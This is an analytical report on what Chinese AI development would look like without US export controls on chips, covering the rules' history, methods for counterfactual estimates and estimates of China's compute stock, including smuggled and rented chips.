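# What AI development would look like without export controls on chips

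## What do the export controls restrict, and what would "without them" mean?

Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of listed goods, software or services to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. Since 2018 the United States and its allies have used such rules to keep China from buying the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make them. The US government gives mainly military reasons. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and administers the American rules, says that AI models trained on advanced chips could help China design weapons, plan military operations and watch its own population.

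To judge whether the export controls have worked, analysts compare the actual world with an imagined one without them, called a no-controls counterfactual. Counting China's chips today is not enough, because China might have had few anyway. Analysts must also choose a baseline, which specifies exactly which controls the imagined world lacks and from what date.

### Chips, memory and machines

The two main parts of an AI chip are the processor and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The processor does enormous numbers of simple multiplications in parallel. HBM consists of stacks of fast memory beside the processor that hold the model's numbers and feed them to it. A fast processor with slow memory sits idle much of the time, so no company can build a leading AI chip without HBM.

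Making an AI chip involves companies in several countries. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design leading processors, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chip factories depend on machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, especially lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with light. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the most advanced kind, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Each costs more than $100 million, and only a handful of chipmakers own any, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). In China, Huawei designs AI chips, the partly state-owned SMIC manufactures them, and CXMT makes memory. In mid-2025, Huawei still bought or smuggled most of the HBM for its processors from abroad.

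Under the "foreign direct product" rules, goods that companies make abroad with US technology, software or tools can need a US licence. The Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* that every advanced chip factory in the world depends on US technology. The rules therefore also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese designer.

AI developers need these chips in bulk. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers using a vast body of text, which no single chip could finish in a useful time. Developers link thousands of chips and split the work among them, so the speed of the links matters as well as the speed of each chip. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Running the finished model for users, known as inference, takes additional chips, roughly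 in proportion to how much people use it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had to restrict access to its R1 model in early 2025, presumably because it had too few chips. All this computing power is usually called compute.

### From the EUV refusal to the remote-access rule

- 2018–19: The US government urged the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling an EUV machine to SMIC, and the Dutch blocked the sale. Otherwise, by the AI Frontiers account, China would have received its first machine in 2019. It has never received one.
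- October 2022: BIS restricted chips and chipmaking equipment together. Sellers now needed a licence for any chip that could both perform 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second, in CSIS's summary. BIS would normally refuse, a policy it calls a presumption of denial. The equipment rules covered Chinese factories making processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, along with advanced memory, as the agency announced in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Americans could no longer help such factories without a licence. Japan and the Netherlands soon adopted similar equipment controls.
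- October 2023: Nvidia had kept its Chinese business by slowing the links between chips. Its A800 and H800 calculated about as fast as its flagship A100 and H100 but stayed under the data-exchange limit. BIS rewrote the test to catch them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the licence requirement to more countries, and tightened it for companies with a Chinese parent wherever they operate. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with far less arithmetic power.
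- December 2024: BIS added HBM to the controls, along with more equipment and new powers over foreign-made machines, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It also put more firms on the Entity List, which names organisations that can receive most US technology only under licence.
- April 2025: The US government required a licence for the H20, and Nvidia stopped selling it to China.
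- January 2026: BIS loosened its policy for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, an improved H100. It now considers applications to sell them to China case by case.
- November 2026: BIS extended the controls to remote access, in which a Chinese company rents chips in a data centre abroad instead of importing them.

### The rules in force in December 2026

The equipment controls of 2022, 2023 and 2024 all still apply, and China cannot buy EUV machines, though it can get older ones. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that SMIC and Huawei are acquiring deep ultraviolet immersion machines, the generation before EUV, and repurposing them. It calls this a critical gap in the rules.

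The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews licence applications for finished chips according to how powerful the chips are, and it presumes denial for Nvidia's newest products. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review only for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory that delivers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200's TPP is about 15,800. The exporter must certify that American customers will face no delay and that it will ship to China no more than half as many units as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips. Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau.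 If a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre in another country, BIS still presumes denial.

Remote access had been the largest gap in the controls, because it let Chinese firms rent chips they could not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100s, which is small compared with the clusters of thousands of chips used to train leading models. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. It also adds a general licence requirement for Indonesia,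 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on, though most sales there to US-headquartered companies are exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Evidence about Chinese AI up to the end of 2026 therefore comes almost entirely from a period when Chinese firms could still rent these chips.

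Two much-discussed rules currently restrict nothing. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. It has also suspended until 10 January 2027 a rule that would extend the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies, as it announced in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Controls on AI models themselves are a separate matter: in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered one American developer to seek licences before giving any foreigner its two most advanced models, an episode that Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) examine in *Sovereign by necessity?*

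### Counting unlike chips

China's stock of AI chips includes A100s, H20s, Huawei's Ascend chips and many others, so analysts convert them to a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. They divide a chip's peak speed, in operations per second on 8-bit numbers, by that of an H100, then multiply by the number of chips. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimates that China bought 1,495,352 H20s. An H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's peak speed, so those chips count as about 224,000 H100-equivalents. Some analysts use the same method to count in B300-equivalents, named after a newer Nvidia chip.

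The unit works tolerably for training, where arithmetic is often the bottleneck, but it can be badly misleading for inference. A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip must read a large part of the model from memory, so memory speed often limits how fast the model can answer. The H20 reads its memory at about 4.0 terabytes a second and the H100 at about 3.35, which is why ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better for serving users. Measuring by memory speed instead would make the same 1.5 million H20s equal to about 1.8 million H100s, eight times as many as measuring by arithmetic does.

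Peak speed also leaves out software, memory capacity and the links between chips. Nvidia slowed the links on the A800 and H800, but this barely reduced their value in H100-equivalents, even though BIS had chosen link speed as a criterion because large training clusters depend on it. Chinese chips may also fall short of their advertised speeds, which outsiders have had little chance to test.

### Four worlds to compare with

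"Without export controls" can describe at least three different worlds. Analysts also use a fourth comparison, in which the controls exist and work perfectly.

| Alternative world | How it differs from the actual one | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free chip sales | From October 2022 China can buy any AI chip; the equipment controls stay | What did the chip controls do on their own? |
| No controls at all | From 2018 China can buy both chips and equipment, including EUV machines | What has the whole policy done? |
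| Controls lifted now | History runs as it did until December 2026, then sales become free | What would happen if governments ended the controls? |
| Perfect enforcement | The controls exist and nothing leaks | How much do the leaks matter? |

Unrestricted chip sales would be a smaller change than they sound, because Nvidia kept selling to China legally for most of the period. It sold the A800 and H800 until October 2023 and the H20 until April 2025. In 2024 alone, China reportedly imported around a million downgraded Nvidia chips. The effect of the chip controls is the difference between those purchases and what Chinese firms would have bought without restrictions. Counting every H100 they might have wanted as a loss would overstate that effect.

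Removing the equipment controls as well changes far more. In AI Frontiers' scenario, SMIC gets its first EUV machine in 2019 and then buys many more with heavy state investment. It becomes the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Western chipmakers invest less because they expect low profits, and CXMT can make advanced HBM more easily. The forecast is bold because it has SMIC overtaking Samsung and Intel, which also own EUV machines. That result depends on SMIC's skill with the machines as well as its access to them.

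An analyst also has to decide how far back "no controls at all" should go. The United States had restricted chip technology for decades before 2018. In 2015 it stopped Intel from selling high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, and later sanctions on Huawei drove its chip-design arm out of the market for several years. Every version of the scenario should include China's policy of self-reliance. Chinese leaders have sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades, in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security, so even with free access to foreign chips, China would have spent heavily on replacing them.

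A government deciding what to do next faces the third of these worlds, in which the controls end but their past effects remain. China would keep the chips it has and the suppliers it built up under pressure. ASML could not quickly deliver all the machines that SMIC might have bought since 2019, and Beijing, which is now trying to do without American chips, might not let its companies buy freely. Findings about what the controls did from 2022 to 2026 therefore cannot be applied directly to the decision whether to end them.

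*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, comes closest to an estimate for that decision. It projects the compute gap, here the ratio of all the compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese firms, under two scenarios. In one, Washington strikes a deal that channels Chinese rentals through large American cloud companies. In the other, Washington enforces the controls strictly and withdraws the H200 licences.

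| Rhodium scenario | Compute gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Compute gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Deal with China | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The choice of policy changes the ratio more than threefold if Chinese factories struggle, but less than twofold if they do well. Both scenarios keep some controls, though, and lifting them entirely could narrow the gap further than the deal does.

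Strict enforcement in Rhodium's sense also differs slightly from perfect enforcement, since withdrawing the H200 licences changes the rules. The distinction matters because Chinese firms have both broken the rules and used gaps in them. Better policing would reduce smuggling, which is illegal, but inspectors cannot stop firms from buying older lithography machines that the rules don't cover. Remote access before November 2026 is harder to classify because Morrison Foerster calls BIS's current claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. Smuggled and rented chips together make up about half of the compute in ChinaTalk's rough count, so an analyst who blames lax enforcement for all of that half will overstate what more inspectors could have achieved.

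Analysts can reach opposite verdicts from the same facts if they use different baselines. In 2025 the US Commerce Secretary told Congress that Huawei would make only about 200,000 AI chips that year. An analyst who compares this with a world without any controls would conclude that they crippled Chinese chipmaking, because SMIC would otherwise have had EUV machines for years. If only the restrictions on chip sales were lifted, SMIC would still lack those machines, and the main change would be that Huawei faced more competition from Nvidia. An analyst who uses that baseline would conclude that the restrictions probably helped Huawei. Critics made this argument in September 2022, when only the restrictions on chip sales were public, and CSIS called their reasoning sound. In its view, the equipment controls that followed in October completed the policy by stopping Chinese manufacturers from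 filling the gap Nvidia left.

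## What makes a counterfactual about export controls credible?

Once an analyst has chosen a baseline, the effect of the export controls has a simple definition:

effect = outcome with the controls − outcome without them

The outcome can be anything measurable, such as the number of AI chips in China on a given day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has 2 million chips and would have had 5 million without the controls. The controls then reduced the total by 3 million. Nobody can observe the second number, because the controls were imposed. It always comes from an argument, and any error in it produces an equal error in the estimated effect. If the right figure were 3 million instead of 5 million, the controls would have reduced the total by only 1 million.

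Political scientists face the same problem when they ask what caused a war or a revolution, and they have developed tests for counterfactual arguments.

### Tests from political science

Fearon (1991) argues in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that researchers who cannot run an experiment have only two ways to test a causal claim. They can imagine the same case without the supposed cause, or they can look for real cases that lack it. Comparing real cases also requires a counterfactual. Someone who compares Chinese firms on the Entity List with firms that are not on it must assume that the listed firms would have fared like the others if they had not been listed. If the US government listed the fastest-growing firms, that assumption is false and the comparison is misleading.

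An imagined case must be supported by historical facts and by general principles that people accept on other grounds. It has no margin of error. Fearon's main test is "cotenability", which requires the imagined change to be compatible with everything the analyst keeps the same. He gives the example of Stephen Van Evera's argument that war would have been much less likely in 1914 if European leaders had not believed so strongly in striking first. Scott Sagan replied that purely defensive armies could not have made credible threats on behalf of their allies, which might have led to war by another route. If Sagan is right, Van Evera cannot remove the belief and leave the rest of 1914 unchanged.

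Fearon rejects the common objection that the imagined change could never have happened. A critic can't refute a claim about export controls by saying that Washington would never have left China alone. The critic has to show that leaving China alone would have changed something else that matters, such as how much Beijing spent on its own chips. Fearon expects specific policy decisions to pass this test more easily than broad causes such as nationalism, because leaders often considered other choices at the time. This favours counterfactuals about export controls, at least over short periods.

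Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six criteria, which Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, sets out and criticises. Applied to export controls, they come to roughly this:

| Criterion | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Which controls are missing, from what date, and what outcome changes? |
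| Logical consistency | Do the analyst's assumptions fit together? |
| Minimal rewriting of history | How many known facts does the analyst have to change? |
| Consistency with theory | Does the link from chips to the outcome fit established theory? |
| Consistency with statistics | Does it fit established statistical patterns? |
| Testable implications | Does the same reasoning predict anything that someone can check in the real world? |

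Virmajoki doubts that counterfactuals should always change as little of history as possible, since a far-fetched change can still reveal a real cause. He accepts this as a practical rule, because the further a scenario departs from history, the fewer real cases there are to compare it with. A world in which China bought EUV machines from 2019 is harder to judge than one in which Nvidia kept selling A100s to China, even if the machines mattered more.

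These criteria leave a lot to judgement. Tetlock and Belkin themselves worried that each school of thought could produce its own favourite counterfactuals. Tetlock and Lebow (2001) found some evidence for this in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*. Among professional observers of world politics, those with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to reject suggestions that history could easily have gone differently. Politicians have a further motive to favour particular counterfactuals because, as the political scientist Jack Levy notes, they defend their policies by stressing the disasters they say other choices would have brought.

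*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) offers a more mathematical test, based on how far the imagined case lies from the available data. If one more year of education raises a person's income by $1,000, a straight-line model implies that 50 more years would raise it by $50,000, but no data support the second figure.

They prove a general version of this. Take two statistical models, g₁ and g₂, that fit the existing data about equally well. Let x be the imagined case and x* the centre of the data. Then, approximately,

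|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × |x − x*|

where L₁ and L₂ are limits on how steeply each model can rise or fall. Close to the data, the right-hand side is near zero, so the models must almost agree. Further away they can disagree more and more, and the data cannot show which is right. Suppose China had bought 100,000 chips in one year and 200,000 in the next. Steady growth of 100,000 a year and annual doubling both fit perfectly. Three years later, the first model gives 500,000 chips and the second 1.6 million.

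King and Zeng also checked the common political science question of how countries would fare if autocracies became democracies or the reverse. In 71.6 percent of 5,814 country-years (one country in one year), the imagined case lay outside the range of the real ones. Some real autocracies resembled Poland in 1990, for example, but none resembled Canada in 1996. Critics proposed less strict measures, and King and Zeng replied in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009) that those measures rely on assumptions that nobody can test with such data. Analysts of export controls rarely have thousands of cases, but their estimates also depend more on assumptions the further they move from observed conditions. An estimate of what China would have bought in 2023 can draw on its purchases in 2022, whereas an estimate for 2026 depends much more on the analyst's model.

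### Four ways to build the missing world

Analysts of export controls mostly use four methods, and each needs its own assumptions.

- Reconstruction from blocked sales starts with goods that governments stopped. SMIC reportedly ordered an EUV machine in April 2018, and AI Frontiers built its scenario of a much stronger SMIC on the blocked delivery. The analyst must assume that the buyer would have kept buying such machines and learned to use them well.
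- Counts of chips add up what China has. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected 4.6 million AI chips in China at the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States. It left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Even a perfect count gives only the outcome with the controls, so the analyst must still assume how many chips China would otherwise have bought.
- Scenario models project chip production and purchases under different policies. The analyst must assume growth rates and decide how governments and companies would react. Rhodium Group's projection for 2030, for example, depends heavily on how fast Chinese chip production grows.
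- Comparison of affected with unaffected firms usually relies on difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected one. The analyst must assume that both groups would have developed alike without the controls. The controls must also have left the second group alone, which is doubtful if its members took over business that restricted firms lost.

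### Would China already lead in AI?

The boldest well-known claim about the missing world comes from Gregory Allen, who directed the AI centre at CSIS. In March 2025, in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, he called it "entirely possible" that China would already be ahead of the United States in AI without export controls. That December he told a Senate subcommittee that, had the Biden administration not blocked advanced AI chips, the first cluster of a million AI chips would possibly, "perhaps even likely", be in China. His testimony is Allen (2025), *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Put together, the argument has four premises:

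1. Before the controls, leading Chinese firms already produced more AI patents than American ones. They published nearly as many highly cited papers and spent nearly as much on data centres.
2. More compute produces better AI, and compute is the largest advantage that the United States has over China.
3. Without the controls, Chinese firms would have bought chips on an American scale. Allen quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that chip bans were.
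4. Nvidia could not make enough chips for everyone, so most chips sold to China would have come out of American orders.

The fourth premise greatly affects the compute gap. Suppose American firms hold 10 million chips and Chinese firms hold 2 million, a ratio of 5 to 1. If 2 million of the American firms' chips had gone to Chinese firms instead, the ratio would be 8 to 4, or 2 to 1.

The claim about the cluster is clear because it removes only the restrictions on chip sales and specifies an outcome that anyone could check. "Ahead in AI" is much vaguer, because it could mean having the best model, the most users or the most research. Both claims start with only a small change to history, since Washington would just have had to keep the policy it had until October 2022.

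The patents and papers are weaker evidence than they seem. If they predicted who leads in AI, China should have been ahead before the controls could take effect. But the American firm OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, within weeks of the first broad controls, and a few weeks without new chips cannot explain why no Chinese company released such a product first. The patents and papers may still show that China had enough skilled researchers to use more chips, which is the only point in the argument that depends on them.

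The million-chip cluster is also far outside the range of the data. In mid-2022, when China could still buy Nvidia's best chips, DeepSeek's parent company had just over 10,000 A100s, about a hundredth of that number, and CSIS reports that only four other Chinese companies had as many. Chinese buyers later bought a total of 790,000 A800s and H800s, Nvidia's only slightly weaker substitutes, according to CSIS. A million-chip cluster would have needed more chips than all of them together obtained while these near-equivalents were legally on sale. Chinese purchases could have grown that much by 2026, as American ones did, but the earlier figures cannot show that they would have.

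Liang's remark suggests that money was no obstacle at DeepSeek's scale, but it is also weak evidence that a million leading chips would have been affordable. Leading chips cost between $25,000 and $60,000 each, by Allen's figures, so a million would cost $25 billion to $60 billion. That is at least 15 times the roughly $1.6 billion that the consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek and its parent had spent on servers. Similar spending by Chinese and American firms on data centres before 2022 does not show that Chinese firms would have matched the American boom that followed.

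Cotenability is another difficulty. Allen argues convincingly that Beijing would pursue independence from American technology whatever Washington did. Chinese authorities had ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to remove foreign technology within three years. The same authorities might not have let a national champion build the world's largest AI cluster from American chips, though perhaps they would have while Huawei had nothing comparable. The cluster could also have used Huawei's own chips, which TSMC was making before the United States cut Huawei off in 2020. But that version requires removing the first Trump administration's controls as well, and Allen's claim about the cluster removes only Biden's.

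The assumption that chips are scarce also becomes weaker over time. In 2023, a chip sold to China probably meant one fewer for another buyer. Over several years, though, extra Chinese orders would have given TSMC and the memory makers a reason to expand, so American firms would have lost fewer chips than if supply had been fixed.

Allen's argument gives good reason to think that Chinese firms would have had considerably more compute without the chip controls. It also supports his cautious statement that it is "possible" China would be ahead, but that could mean a 5 percent chance or a 50 percent one. His evidence does not make a Chinese million-chip cluster likely. Barath Harithas, who wrote CSIS's own chip count, expected that China could pool enough chips for clusters approaching that size even under the controls. If Harithas was right, where the first such cluster is built depends on how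 Chinese firms and officials share out their chips as well as on how many they can buy.

### Common errors

Many public arguments about the controls leave out what would have happened without them. The simplest compare China before and after October 2022 and attribute the difference to the controls. SMIC's 7-nanometre chips show how this can mislead. When the chips became famous in 2023 for their use in a Huawei phone, many commentators took them as a sign that the controls had failed or even backfired, but SMIC had been making 7-nanometre chips since July 2021. Industries without controls also changed quickly. Allen points out that China came to dominate solar cells and advanced rapidly in electric cars while the United States restricted neither, and he uses these cases to warn against judging export controls by anecdote.

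The period before controls can be a poor baseline, because companies react to controls they expect. Yangtze Memory, a Chinese chipmaker, began replacing American suppliers in 2019, when no significant US export controls applied to it, and put more than 800 people on the task. Fear of American controls caused this effort, but someone comparing China before and after 2022 would count it as something China was doing anyway.

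Another frequent mistake is to judge the whole policy by one strong Chinese model. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, CyberScoop reported that experts who had expected the controls to secure American dominance were reconsidering. But DeepSeek developed R1 with the controls in place, so the model cannot show what the company would have done with more chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* adds that developers outside China would adopt DeepSeek's efficient methods and use them to build larger models.

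Supporters of the controls can also mistake ordinary compute shortages for effects of the controls. CSIS treats DeepSeek's outages and its halt to new sign-ups as evidence that the controls were working, but a fast-growing AI service can run out of compute in any country. OpenAI, which was also short of chips, had to limit use of its GPT-4.5 model at about the same time.

Analysts also go wrong when they assume Beijing's policy would have been the same without controls. In April 2018 the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American components. Chinese leaders treated this as a turning point, and the central government later told local governments to do everything in their power to promote the chip industry. A counterfactual without any controls should therefore leave out some of the spending that followed, but not all of it, since by 2015 Beijing had already set targets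 for self-sufficiency in chips. According to Allen, the controls clearly increased China's desire to replace foreign equipment, but whether they sped up the replacement also depends on how hard the equipment is to make and how much foreign help Chinese firms lost.

Finally, the controls as officials designed them differ greatly from the controls that China actually faced. The US government expected the October 2022 rules to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017. Officials did not realise that Nvidia could produce the A800 almost at once, by blowing tiny fuses on finished A100s. Later rules leaked as well:

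- TSMC made more than 2 million processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon) for Huawei through shell companies, government officials told CSIS. Each Ascend 910C uses two, and about three quarters survived assembly, so they were enough for roughly 750,000 working chips.
- News of the restrictions on high-bandwidth memory came out months before they took effect in December 2024. Huawei used the time to stockpile at least a year's supply, according to CSIS's industry sources.
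- In early 2025, Japan and the Netherlands still let their companies service machines already installed in Chinese factories, which Rhodium Group considered a critical gap.

An analyst who assumes that the rules worked as written will omit these chips and services from the account of what actually happened and overstate what the controls achieved. It is just as unsafe to infer that even tight controls would achieve little, because the results of a leaky policy are poor evidence of what a tight one would do.

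## How many more AI chips would China have had?

Chinese firms had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of compute in spring 2026, according to ChinaTalk's count, the most detailed one publicly available. A rough calculation suggests they would have had about 4.2 million, or one and a half times as much, if they had been free to buy foreign chips since 2022. Both numbers are uncertain, because the first depends on guesses about smuggling and renting, and the second on a guess about how much China would have bought.

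### The actual stock

ChinaTalk estimated four sources of compute separately. For each it gave a range that it was 90 percent confident contained the true figure.

| Source | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Foreign chips smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
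| Chips abroad that Chinese firms rent | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Company accounts and shipment figures show most of the legal purchases and the Chinese production. H20s make up nearly half of the compute China bought legally, and H800s another quarter. Huawei supplied about 700,000 of the 904,000 Chinese-made H100-equivalents, assuming its chips reach their advertised speed. If they ran 30 percent slower, China's total would fall by about 200,000.

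ChinaTalk used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the number of rented chips and the number smuggled in 2025. The analyst gives each unknown quantity, such as the size of a ByteDance cluster in Malaysia, a range of plausible values and says how likely each value is. A computer then picks a value for every quantity at random, adds them up and repeats this 200,000 times. The estimate is the median of these totals. The method shows how the analyst's uncertainties combine, but it cannot correct a badly chosen range. ChinaTalk's median for smuggling in 2025 was 240,000 H100-equivalents until news broke of an alleged scheme involving $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips. The analyst then raised the lower bound, and the median rose to 312,000.

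The range for the total is probably too wide. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures, which would be right only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out and the range would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

A second ChinaTalk analyst worked from the other end and estimated how much compute China's AI services need. The two compared results only after finishing. ChinaTalk's demand-side calculation has four steps:

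1. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services need about 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock.
2. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55 percent of the time, so these services require about 431,000.
3. Training needs another 128,000 or so, which brings the minimum to about 558,000.
4. Only about 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, because others are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 20 percent gives 2.8 million.

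The match with the supply-side count is less impressive than it looks. The last step divides 558,000 chips by a percentage, and ChinaTalk considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible, which gives answers from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. The calculation also seems to allow for idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for users or for the next training run. About 271,000 are working at an average moment, and dividing that number by 20 percent gives only 1.4 million.

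Customs data offer a better check. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI chips, about 10 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. China's share includes chips it made itself. ChinaTalk's total is 1.8 million H100-equivalents if we leave out rented chips, which are outside China. That is 9 percent of the world stock, which ChinaTalk puts at about 20 million using Epoch AI's figure. The two estimates cover somewhat different dates, but their methods have little in common, so their agreement lends some support to ChinaTalk's total.

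CSIS's projection of 4.6 million chips leaves out smuggled and rented chips but still looks much higher, mainly because CSIS counted all chips equally, regardless of speed.

| Chips | CSIS's count | ChinaTalk's count | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | 790,000 | 237,500 | 0.32 (A800), 1.0 (H800) |
| H20 (CSIS also includes the planned B20) | 1.9 million | 1.5 million | 0.15 |
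| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1.9 million | 1.25 million | 0.34 (910B), 0.77 (910C) |

CSIS did not say how many of each model it expected within each pair. If half the chips in the first pair were H800s and Huawei's mix was the one ChinaTalk found, CSIS's 4.6 million chips equal about 1.9 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's figure for the same models is 1.1 million. Most of the gap between the two totals therefore comes from the use of different units. The rest is a disagreement about how many chips Nvidia and Huawei delivered, partly because CSIS made its projection before the US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025.

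### Smuggled and rented chips

Estimates of smuggling share much of their evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, though it could not rule out a number as low as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk used this figure for 2024 and added its own for 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which also draws on the CNAS model, estimates a higher total of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

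Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many AI chips were smuggled into China. The first began with the cases reported by prosecutors and journalists, which totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounted these for allegations that may be false, then scaled them up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered. This gave a median estimate of 530,000. The second method estimated the size of the resale market inside China from the number of sellers and how much each one sells, which gave 700,000. The first estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that is discovered. Before any discount, the known cases would imply fewer than 400,000 H100-equivalents if investigators found 80 percent of the trade, and 3 million if they found 10 percent. Epoch AI considers both rates possible.

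Epoch AI's estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because it includes more chips (466,000 against 378,000) and assumes that more of them were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. A Blackwell B200 has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s.

Some of the reported cases may not be smuggling. More than a third of the compute in Epoch AI's list comes from about 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips to Chinese customers. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). If the chips were in rental data centres all along, they still gave Chinese firms compute, but an analyst who adds smuggled and rented chips together could easily count them twice.

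Newer evidence suggests that smuggling grew. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in Epoch AI's largest cases, the difference would buy roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents. The consultancy SemiAnalysis gave a far larger total in December 2026. Its report *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimated that the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity, and found at least about $11 billion worth of them in public trade statistics for 2026 alone.

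Gigawatts can be converted only roughly into chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that 15 million H100-equivalents need just over 10 gigawatts. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 2 million, or more if most of the chips are new, because newer chips do more work per watt. That is three times Epoch AI's estimate, although SemiAnalysis covers almost another year. The $11 billion would buy perhaps 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents. Adding these to Epoch AI's total for the years to 2025 gives about 1.3 million, well short of 2 million. Outsiders cannot resolve the remaining difference because SemiAnalysis relies partly on private data. Trade statistics also mix AI servers with ordinary ones, and Nanos and colleagues inferred from the high average price that many were AI servers.

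Rented compute is even harder to measure, because cloud companies do not disclose how much they sell to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, with the true figure probably close to the lower bound. ChinaTalk's figure of about a million is consistent with that. Grunewald, who also worked on the CNAS estimate, concluded in November 2026 that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's compute.

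Chinese developers could probably have used the rented chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubted this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but during training the chips exchange data mostly with one another inside the data centre, so the distance to Beijing hardly matters. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The total should therefore include rented compute, at least for the period before the remote-access rule of November 2026.

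Estimates of these chip stocks go out of date quickly. According to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a count from spring 2026 would be far too low for December. The ratio between China's actual stock and the stock it would have had without export controls should stay accurate for longer than either number.

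### A rough estimate without the chip controls

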